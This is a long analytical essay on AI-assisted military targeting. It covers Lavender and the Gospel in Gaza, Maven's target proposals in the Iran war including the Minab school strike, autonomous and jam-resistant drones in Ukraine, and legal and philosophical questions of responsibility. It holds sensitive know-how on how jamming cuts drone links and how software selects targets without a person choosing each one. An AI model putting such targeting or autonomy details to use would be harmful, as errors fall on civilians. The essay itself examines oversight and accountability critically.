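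The number of missed targets is easier to calculate. With a ten-minute minimum per target, the ten reviewers from the earlier example could check 480 targets in their 4,800 minutes, leaving 520 of the 1,000 waiting. If 10% of the proposals were wrong, 468 of those waiting would be real targets. A commander might accept that delay for buildings, which will still be there the next day, but not for rocket launchers that are about to move. An air-defence crew could not wait ten minutes, because an incoming missile would arrive sooner.

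## Human approval of AI-generated target lists

An air-defence crew must decide in seconds. Officers who approve strikes on houses and bases usually have longer, but software can now propose targets faster than they can check them. Israel has used such software in Gaza and the United States against Iran, and both say that people made the decisions. How effective a check those people provided depends on what they saw, how long they had, how often they refused, and what happened after errors.

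### Why most rules leave this software out

Targeting software displays a name, a building or a set of coordinates before anyone activates a weapon. People then approve the strike and send an aircraft. Under the usual definitions, the weapon is the aircraft's bomb, and the targeting software doesn't make it any more autonomous.

Such programs therefore fall outside the Pentagon's senior review. They probably fall outside the Geneva definition too, unless they are connected to a weapon that can attack by itself. A strict human-in-the-loop rule would not restrict them either.

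There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there, because staff officers have always worked from maps, card indexes and intelligence summaries, and a rule for everything that influences the choice of a target would cover even spreadsheets. But the exclusion assumes that the officer's decision makes a difference. Suppose one army sends out drones that attack whoever is on a list, while another has an officer look at each name for 20 seconds first. Most proposed rules treat the two very differently, though the second army avoids only the mistakes that someone can spot in 20 seconds.

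Humanitarian law requires both armies to verify their targets, but it does not specify how to test the software, what the screen should show or how long a review should take.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to one journalist. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, describes software that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, most of them junior. According to a Guardian report archived by the AI Incident Database, four of the six officers said the software listed as many as 37,000 men at one point early in the war. The Guardian relied on the same six officers, so its report does not independently confirm Abraham's.

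+972 also reported on two related programs. One, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposed buildings and facilities to bomb. The Conversation recounts that a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". The other, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a man marked by Lavender returned home, often to his family.

Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had chosen someone, according to a passage republished by Longreads (2024). One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the target was male. That check catches very few kinds of mistake. It would reveal that the software had marked a militant's wife, but not that it had marked his brother or a male neighbour who now used his old phone.

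Abraham's sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. They said the army arrived at this figure about two weeks into the war by manually checking a sample of several hundred names, and then gave officers general permission to use the lists. If the rate held for all 37,000 men, about 3,700 were on the list by mistake. The number wrongly attacked may be lower, because not everyone on the list became the target of a strike. Checking that a target was male would have caught hardly any of these errors, because the list was made up of men.

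At 20 seconds per name, ten reviewers could get through 37,000 names in less than three working days. If they spent 48 minutes on each, as in the earlier example with 100 targets, they would need 370 working days.

No source gives a refusal rate, though one officer's description of the human role as a "rubber stamp" suggests that refusals were rare. Abraham's sources said that after strikes on junior suspects, they often did not know whether the bomb had killed the intended man, let alone how many civilians had died. Without this information, the army cannot find out whether its 10% error estimate was right.

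The Israeli military denied much of this in a statement to the Guardian. The IDF says it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on militants, not a list of people the army may attack. It says its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike.

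The denial that AI identifies militants contradicts the officers' accounts. The British defence think tank RUSI concludes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless Israel gives them access to its systems. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as AI, since a database that combines phone records, photographs and past reports could provide much of the information needed to identify someone without its owner calling it AI.

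The IDF's account of its procedure is easier to reconcile with the officers' testimony, because the IDF describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they and their colleagues did. Both could be accurate if officers under pressure treated the required verification as a formality. Testimony from six officers also cannot show what every unit did, and some analysts may have done all the checks the directives require.

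### Maven and the war with Iran

There are far more official statements about the American case, but they contain little about individual approvals. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports. With Anthropic's language model Claude, it suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post account cited in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*.

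American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls ten times what was possible before Maven. After three weeks, the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures reported by Al-Monitor (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of the strikes.

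Several people handle a target before anyone attacks it. Defense One (2026) describes intelligence staff who build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist then matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the results into orders for aircrews. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, promised in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as DefenseScoop reported. He added that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

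An average of one target every 86 seconds (1,000 in 24 hours) does not show how long each review took, because many officers can work in parallel and staff may have prepared the opening targets months earlier. Time pressure was probably worse for targets that the military found during the war. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets. Feldstein is an informed outsider, but no measured review times are public.

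No one has published how often officers rejected a target that Maven had proposed. That figure would be more informative than the assurance that people decide, especially if it were published with the number of rejections that later turned out to be justified.

An approver also needs to know how far to trust the software. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. These figures are old and cover object recognition rather than complete target files, so they are a poor guide to the error rate in Iran. But they show why an approver would need the accuracy figure for conditions like those in the image on the screen, not just an overall figure.

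### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war, revealed more about the approval process than any official description has. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, named at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children. A UN fact-finding mission found in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If so, the missiles hit the building because someone had assigned it as their target. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

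The United States had once classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. Central Command took the target's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to unnamed people familiar with the military's preliminary inquiry cited in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.

An analyst had noticed by 2019 that the site seemed to have changed, according to press reports cited in a letter to the Pentagon from Senator Schiff's office (2026). The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that investigators blamed a missed note and systems that did not exchange information. Three unnamed sources also told CNN that the target-development platform contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that the military ignored them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before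 deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

These accounts are compatible because the analyst's note was about this building, while the warnings were about the age of the intelligence. But they suggest different remedies, since connecting the databases would have helped the note reach a reviewer without making anyone act on the warnings.

A fresh check could have been quick. The school had a website and appeared in a local business listing, and satellite images from the months before the strike showed playground markings, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

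Nobody has publicly shown that AI caused the mistake. The military was using Maven that day, and O'Connor notes reports that attribute the mistake to both over-reliance on AI and old intelligence. But the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, and wrong coordinates in a database could have led to the same strike without any AI. Central Command declined in March to say whether AI had a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Maven may also have sped an old entry through the process and left less time for anyone to question it, but there is no published evidence that it did.

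The response to the error has been slow. Investigators submitted their findings in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by late November. Cohen reported in July, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that commanders had completed two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week but had held off ordering the third, a review of the intelligence behind the strike. The UN mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*).

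Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software is well suited to detecting that a file is years old or that a satellite image shows a new wall. But if CNN's sources are right, the military already had warnings and ignored them. A stronger safeguard would block a target until a named person had recorded a new check, though some targets would move in the meantime and be lost.

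Hudson proposes requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after any strike that causes grave civilian harm. Because civilian harm would trigger the rule, it would apply whether or not the software counted as part of a weapon. Commanders would probably object to a pause in the middle of a campaign, and an enemy might stage or exaggerate incidents to force one.

### Faster lists or looser rules

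The error at Minab was misidentifying a building, whereas many civilians in Gaza may have died in strikes that went as planned. One of Abraham's anonymous sources said they had permission to kill 15 to 20 civilians in an attack on a low-ranking militant, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). For a Hamas commander, the army allowed as many as 100, according to a report carried by Nordot. The IDF denies that it assesses strikes by category in this way.

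Later reporting supports part of the testimony. In December 2024 the New York Times described an Israeli order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after the Hamas attack that day, but maintained that it had acted lawfully.

Some blame the army's rules for the civilian deaths, since software does not decide how many are acceptable. If the rules had allowed none, the army could not have bombed most of the men on Lavender's list at home with their families. Others blame the software, because an allowance for civilian deaths does much less harm when analysts can find only a few targets a day. RUSI found that Israel's use of AI in Gaza was more about speed than accuracy.

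Both arguments can be right, because total harm is a product:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × average civilian deaths per strike

In an example with invented numbers, faster software raises an army's strikes from 10 to 100 a day, while looser rules raise the average number of civilian deaths per strike from one to five.

| | 1 death per strike | 5 deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|
| 10 strikes a day | 10 deaths | 50 deaths |
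| 100 strikes a day | 100 deaths | 500 deaths |

Daily deaths rise by 490. Faster software alone would have added 90, and looser rules alone would have added 40. The remaining 360 happen only because the army made both changes, so it makes little sense to attribute them to either one.

The two causes also reinforce each other. A generous allowance for junior militants makes it worthwhile to list thousands of them, and a long list makes commanders want a standard allowance so they don't have to deliberate over every house.

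Separating the causes would require a record of each strike showing whether software or an analyst first proposed the target, how long the reviewer spent on it, the allowance in force, how many civilian deaths the planners expected, how many occurred, and whether the target matched its description in the file. Researchers could then compare targets proposed by software with those proposed by analysts under the same allowance and in similar neighbourhoods.

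Comparing expected with actual deaths would be especially useful. If permissive rules caused most of the harm, actual deaths should roughly match the numbers commanders approved. If bad target lists did, many deaths should come from strikes where planners expected few or none, as was presumably the case at Minab. The comparison would be misleading if planners routinely underestimated how many people were in a house, so the records must also show whether the target was correct.

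Such records would exist only if armies checked afterwards. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same kind of error faster.

If the accounts of Gaza are accurate, the looser rules took effect about two weeks before officers received general permission to use Lavender's lists. Comparing strikes before and after that permission might therefore show what Lavender added. But the comparison would be rough even with complete records, because the Gospel was already in use and Israel's ground invasion began within days of the permission.

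An American precedent has a similar problem. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation of early military AI in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose when the technology arrived, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, a month before the Pentagon set up Project Maven. The looser rules could explain the rise and could also have hidden any improvement from the software.

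## When there is no time or no radio link for a human decision

The officers who approved targets in Gaza and Iran had a working screen and at least a few seconds for each decision. A ship's crew under missile attack may not have that long. If an enemy is jamming a drone's signal, the pilot may have plenty of time to decide but no way to send the drone a decision.

### Twenty-eight seconds

Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 km away, flying at 900 metres per second.

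25,000 m ÷ 900 m/s ≈ 28 seconds

If eight missiles arrive together, an officer who had to approve each shot would have about 28 seconds in total, or 3.5 seconds per missile. Some of that time would go to confirming each track on radar and letting an interceptor fly out to meet the missile. If those steps take 5 and 10 seconds, the officer has 13 seconds left, or about 1.6 seconds per missile, which is enough time to press a button but hardly enough to make a decision.

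Navies accept supervised automatic guns such as the Phalanx partly because an incoming missile may leave no time for a human decision, and if the crew wait too long, they may all die. The conditions are also unusually favourable for automatic fire. A missile has nobody on board, and very few other things approach a warship that fast. The gun covers a small area around the ship, and the crew can limit automatic fire to the minutes when they expect an attack.

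The supervising sailor's veto probably doesn't give them control over each shot. If a person needs four seconds to notice a wrong track, understand the problem and reach the switch, they might stop one mistake in the 13 seconds, and none if the gun fires at the wrong object first. A supervisor who hesitates because they aren't sure also lets the gun fire.

The veto is more useful for stopping the whole system in advance, for example when a sailor knows a friendly helicopter is due back. Most of the crew's control comes from decisions made beforehand, including when to switch to automatic mode and how fast an object must be moving to match the target profile. Crews and commanders can get these decisions wrong too, as the Army did when it made automatic mode the default for Patriot.

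Slower attackers leave time for a human to approve an interception. A Shahed, the propeller-driven drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, flies at roughly 180 km/h, so it takes more than eight minutes to cover 25 km. Ukraine has shot one down with an interceptor drone that automated 95% of the engagement, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. According to prm.ua, the operator still tracks the targets, selects one and orders the attack.

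Most of the conditions that make the ship's gun acceptable are missing when a drone searches for targets. Trucks have drivers, and an army truck can look much like a civilian one. The drone may search for an hour over ground that nobody on its own side can see. Its targets may also be people. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* lists infantry among the targets in a set of 5 million battlefield images that Ukrainian companies can use to train their software.

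The time pressure is usually weaker as well. If a commander takes ten seconds to approve a strike on a supply truck, the truck may escape, but the delay is unlikely to endanger the commander's own forces. There are exceptions, such as a rocket launcher about to fire, but the main reason to make attack drones autonomous is that they can lose their radio link.

### How jamming cuts out the pilot

A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by watching its video and sending commands back. A jammer drowns out those commands with noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so the jammer's advantage grows as the drone approaches it. If the pilot is 20 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer's signal at the drone is about 1,600 times stronger (40²). The drone also flies lower as it attacks, so hills or buildings may block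 the pilot's signal. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last few hundred metres.

Reuters reports that jamming is now "ubiquitous" on the front lines. In its article *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot called Mex describes hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away. Mex said that without the software's guidance, "we simply could not hit it".

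Most of this software takes over only at the end of the flight. It draws a box around an object in the video, the operator selects that object, and the software steers the drone to keep it in view, with or without a radio link. The Hornet, an American-designed drone that Ukraine uses against supply convoys, can lock on from an average of 300 to 500 metres, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*. At the cruising speed of 99 km/h given in StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026), it would hit 11 to 18 seconds later. The target rarely changes in that time.

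Drones can also avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, though the cable limits their range. UNITED24 Media reports that the Hornet can stay in contact through the Starlink satellite network. Russia has no equivalent network. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, argues that without one, or a complex chain of relays, Russia can hit only known coordinates far behind the front. To hit moving targets there, it needs drones that can find them on their own. If that is right, the side with worse communications has more reason to remove the human from the decision.

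### How common it is and how well it works

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, still titled its assessment *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance for the final attack spread to small drones on a large scale in 2025 and to mid-range drones in 2026.

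By September 2026 Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or over 100 a day, and most of their strikes relied on AI guidance, according to a defence source quoted by Rozouvan (2026) in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*. The Ukrainian government wants every drone at the front to have AI guidance software. Its Ministry of Defence reports in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it does not give the starting number.

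The gain in accuracy seems large. CSIS's interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers suggest that autonomous navigation, including on the final approach, raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine. The two claims roughly agree, since an army needs about eight drones per hit at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%. Kirichenko (2025) puts the earlier rate at 30–50% and the new one at around 80%. A Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones credits the Hornet with a success rate of more than 80%, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

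A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting the unit had tried was "raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. The Ukrainian government has since tested seven companies' drones against a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. Each drone had to lock on from at least 500 metres and hit the vehicle with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed, but passing required only two hits in three attempts, so a drone that hits half the time would have a 50% chance of passing.

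All these figures measure whether a drone hits what it is aiming at. They don't show whether it was aiming at the right thing, which matters much more once software chooses the target. In describing its test, the ministry mentions no civilian vehicles that a drone might have confused with the target. Its image-recognition platform detects 70% of the enemy equipment in video streams, but the ministry does not publish how often the platform labels other objects as enemy equipment.

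### Locked by a person or chosen by software

Ukraine officially maintains that people still decide on every strike, and most of the evidence fits this. In March, KSE Institute (2026), a research body in Kyiv, described Ukraine's military AI as still mainly human-in-the-loop. The Hornet drone's software ranks the vehicles it detects, but an operator approves the target before the drone attacks, according to the German newspaper Bild, cited by UNITED24 Media. Many drones also navigate to their targets autonomously, but they follow a programmed route, so whoever programmed the route chose the target.

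The best-documented exception is a Russian Molniya drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials and on experts who examined the wreckage. The drone had a camera but no antenna, and it flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. It carried a small Nvidia computer costing a few hundred dollars. The computer's contents were not encrypted, so the experts could read code that they said showed which objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

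Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. The drone's missing antenna shows that no pilot was steering it at the end, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either. The important evidence is the code, which outsiders know only from the experts' description. The Times photographed two similar drones but did not publish pictures of the wreckage from the attack.

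Even here, people made part of the choice by sending the drone to a particular petrol station, where software apparently picked an object such as a propane tank. If the station was the target, the software chose only where to hit it, but if the drone would have attacked any propane tank that came into view, the software chose the target. Requiring a person to select the target would not have protected the station in either case, because a person had already selected the station.

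Ukraine may have gone further two years earlier. According to SOFX, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says that ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a set area near Chasiv Yar and switched to a "Terminator mode" in which they found and attacked targets by themselves. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the drones cut their communications and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the claim. But a former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

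| | What a person chose | What software chose | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornet strikes, 2026 | The vehicle | The path over the last few hundred metres | Official statements, strike videos and press reports |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | The petrol station | Which object to hit there | Ukrainian analysis of wreckage |
| Chasiv Yar, about 2024 | The area | Each target | One developer's account |

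OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an AI-written entry in an incident database, describes a Russian drone that searches for targets without any radio link and has attacked people at markets. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance. Some Russian designs can also select their own targets, but it is unclear whether the drones used that night did so.

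Experts who write that nobody yet has such weapons often use a stricter definition. CSIS finds that no country has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy, meaning a drone that receives a goal and plans everything else, including its route and how to strike. Yet the same paper describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. A weapon with much less autonomy than that can still select and attack its own targets, as the Harpy has done since the 1990s.

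### Deciding in advance

If nobody can reach a weapon after launch, people can still control it by limiting beforehand where it searches, how long it searches, what it may attack and how many attacks it may make. The CCW experts have discussed all four limits.

Take the drone that hunts armoured vehicles in a 10 km square for two hours. Suppose that six civilian vehicles an hour come into its view that look somewhat like its targets, and that it mistakes 5% of them. The expected number of mistaken attacks is

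6 per hour × 2 hours × 0.05 = 0.6

Cutting the search to a 5 km square for half an hour reduces both the area and the time to a quarter, so the expected number of mistakes falls to a sixteenth, or about 0.04. But if the tanks are spread as evenly as the civilian traffic, the drone also finds a sixteenth as many tanks, and the same share of its attacks are mistakes. To lower that share, the commander needs to know where the tanks are or choose a type of target that civilian traffic doesn't resemble. Limiting the number of attacks doesn't make each one more accurate, but it caps the damage if the software is much worse than expected.

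These limits depend on what the commander knows at launch. In a hypothetical case, surveillance at 14:00 shows only army trucks on a supply road 100 km away. A commander launches a drone as fast as a Hornet, with orders to attack one truck on a 5 km stretch between 15:00 and 15:15. At 14:30 shelling blocks the main road out of a nearby town, and families leave by the supply road in borrowed army trucks. The drone arrives just after 15:00 and destroys the first truck it detects.

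The drone stayed within every limit, and the order may have been lawful on the facts at 14:00. If the commander learned about the families at 14:40, the law would require him or her to cancel the attack, but this would be impossible without a link. With a working link, an operator would have decided whether to approve the strike seconds before impact, with a chance to see who was in the truck.

Allowing the drone to attack only tanks would have protected the families, since civilians are unlikely to travel in one. Engineers could also program the drone to abandon its attack unless it receives a short coded message renewing its permission when it is near the target. Such a message is easier to get through jamming than live video. But the enemy could then save its trucks by jamming the message, so a commander would be tempted to let the drone attack even when no message arrives.

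Limits on targets also don't determine what happens when a weapon fails. According to The Insider, the Zaporizhzhia drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby without reaching the object it had selected.

### Does the side that keeps a person lose?

The competitive argument is that an army whose weapons wait for a human decision will lose to one whose weapons don't. *Small Wars Journal* argues that the first state to make autonomous killing normal will put pressure on the others, including those that would rather keep people in the decision. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former top commander, has said that Ukraine must win the race for such weapons by 2027, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. CSIS adds that Russia learns from every engagement and that the United States cannot match this by deliberating. Molfar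 Intelligence Institute and AIN say that even if the algorithms were wrong 25% of the time, the number of cheap drones would make up for it.

For most attacks, though, waiting for a person adds very little time. If a Hornet flies for an hour to reach a convoy, ten seconds for approval add less than 0.3% to that hour. Speed matters far more in defence against fast missiles, where current American policy already allows automatic fire.

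The accuracy figures also support removing the human less than they might seem to, because the largest gain measured in Ukraine came from automating the flight rather than the choice of target. By CSIS's figures, about 15 of 100 drones would strike successfully without autonomous navigation and about 75 with it, and in both cases people still made the decision to attack. If another 100 drones chose their own targets and were wrong 25% of the time, they would hit at most 75 right targets and 25 wrong ones.

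Those 25 errors may do more harm than wasting 25 drones. Both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so a drone that recognises a type of vehicle may be unable to identify which army it belongs to. A force that keeps hitting its own trucks will have to hold its drones back or keep its troops out of the way. *Small Wars Journal* acknowledges the pressure to automate but warns that opposing swarms could escalate a fight before anyone could intervene. It adds that keeping human control makes it easier to operate with allies.

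A common reply is that human approval need only take seconds, as with Ukraine's interceptor. That works well against a Shahed drone over open country, which is hard to mistake for anything civilian. It works less well against a truck on a road, because an approval quick enough not to hold up the strike may be too quick to catch an error.

The competitive argument is strongest where no radio link can reach the target area. An operator cannot lock on to a truck without seeing it, so the comparison with 75 good strikes no longer applies, and the alternative to an autonomous drone may be no strike. Ukraine is also short of soldiers, and even a strike with one small drone needs several people, which adds to the pressure to use autonomous drones. Having one operator approve targets for ten drones would help, but that operator would soon have the same workload problem as the officers reviewing target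 lists.

The United States is reorganising its forces for this kind of war. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command meant to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon group that CSIS expected to form the command's core began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the request for fiscal 2027 was about $54 billion.

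A memo of 30 November, described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), calls for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new command, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if legislation does not pass.

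None of this commits the United States to weapons that choose their own targets. Much of what the command buys may be drones that people fly or supervise, and Directive 3000.09 still applies. But the memo defines the mission as building unmanned forces quickly and cheaply and "winning the cost exchange", which gives the command a reason to use fewer people per drone. Hegseth also wants engineers and troops to adapt their equipment quickly. Under the directive, a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms requires a new senior review, so a command that updates its drones every few weeks would have a strong incentive to classify most updates as minor.

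## Who answers for an unlawful strike

When a drone attacks without a radio link, nobody can call off a mistaken strike. Suppose an operator launches the hunting drone from the earlier examples into its 10 km square. The drone misidentifies a military ambulance, which humanitarian law protects, as a troop carrier and destroys it, killing the driver, a medic and two wounded soldiers. The operator had no reason to expect an ambulance there, and no test had shown that the seeker confused the two kinds of vehicle.

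After an unlawful strike, someone has to tell the victims' families who is responsible, and there may be no good answer. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where an autonomous weapon does wrong and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible.

### Sparrow's argument

*Killer Robots* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, gives the best-known version of the argument. Sparrow holds that fighting justly requires that someone can be held morally and legally responsible for the deaths. He argues that this is the least respect owed to an enemy, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that nobody is at fault in some accidents, but a weapon fails the condition if its nature makes it "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible for its casualties.

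The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. The more a machine learns from experience, the less its choices reflect what its programmers wrote. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

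Armies usually prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will land off target, and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks an autonomous weapon may be similar enough to artillery if it is merely unpredictable. The comparison fails once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's order then influences the attack but doesn't determine it.

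Sparrow argues that a machine can be responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment must cause suffering. The suffering must be real enough that people would feel they had seriously wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this test. If one did, it would have the moral standing of a soldier, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would no longer spare anyone.

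Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical. Child soldiers are the closest comparison. They act independently enough that the adults who send them do not control them, but they understand too little to be held responsible for what they do.

### Is the gap real, and is it new?

The most direct reply is that people are responsible for the decision to deploy. The operator chose to release a weapon that would pick targets out of the operator's sight, even though they did not choose the ambulance. This reply works well for today's weapons, and Sparrow partly concedes it. The machine in *Killer Robots* knowingly bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. The hunting drone only compares shapes and heat with a target profile. Its mistake is much more like a stray shell than a decision, so the artillery comparison seems to fit.

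Responsibility for taking a risk is different from responsibility for killing a medic, and how serious the risk-taking is depends on what the operator knew. If the army had told the operator that the seeker mistakes one ambulance in twenty for a troop carrier, launching the weapon near a field hospital would be a grave wrong. If the army had said that this never happens, the blame would lie with whoever tested the seeker or summarised the results. If the tests were thorough and the ambulance was an unusual model, perhaps nobody would be to blame.

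Another reply is that other weapons also sometimes leave nobody responsible. A bomb with a broken fin can hit an ambulance even though nobody was careless, and few people think this makes bombs unethical. Sparrow could respond that such accidents are exceptions, but the same would be true of a drone that works well. Suppose it makes 100 strikes, of which 97 hit what the commander intended, two go wrong through someone's carelessness and one goes wrong in a way nobody could have foreseen. Someone can answer for 99 of them. To keep his objection, Sparrow would have to say that the commander isn't responsible for the 97 either, which is plausible only if the machine has aims of its own.

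*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, argues that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle and that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent assumption. One way to argue this is that a machine either follows rules people gave it, so those people are responsible, or truly decides, so the machine itself is responsible. Sparrow's best defence is his comparison with child soldiers, who do seem to fall between the two cases. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, instead challenges the premise that nobody can punish a machine. Neither reply would much comfort the medic's family, since no one thinks the hunting drone can be held responsible for anything.

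### What the law requires

For most war crimes, a prosecutor has to prove that the accused acted wilfully. The Red Cross's commentary on the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions counts recklessness as wilful. A reckless person accepts that a result may happen without being certain that it will. Ordinary negligence does not count, though the commentary says that failing to seek precise information should at least lead to disciplinary action. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, is narrower. Unless it provides otherwise, the accused must have intended the result or known that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

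For the drone's operator, the two readings differ mainly when the operator knew of a serious risk.

| What the operator knew at launch | War crime if only intent and knowledge count? | War crime if recklessness counts? |
|---|---|---|
| The drone would hit the ambulance | Yes | Yes |
| The seeker often confused the two, and ambulances were using the road | Probably not | Probably |
| Nothing, because the operator had not read the test report | No | Probably not |
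| Nothing, because no test had shown the problem | No | No |

The answers could change with the number of launches. An operator who knows that a launch has a 1% chance of hitting an ambulance can hardly know that it will hit one. But if a commander orders 500 such launches and the risks are independent, the chance of hitting at least one ambulance is over 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew this would happen in the ordinary course of events. It is unclear whether a court would consider the whole campaign or each launch separately.

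Command responsibility makes a superior liable for a subordinate's crime if the superior had effective control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that the doctrine can never cover an autonomous weapon's own acts, because a robot cannot have the state of mind that a crime requires, so there is no crime for the commander to prevent.

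Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, suggested in 2013 that states might need to amend the doctrine of command responsibility for autonomous weapons. A commander might then answer for a drone's unlawful strike if they had reason to know that such a strike was likely. But this comes close to making negligence a war crime, and fatal accidents are so common in war that a consistent prosecutor could charge nearly every commander.

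Under existing doctrine, the commander could be liable for the operator's crime if the operator had launched the drone recklessly and the commander had known and done nothing. In the example the operator committed no crime, so the commander is not liable under this rule.

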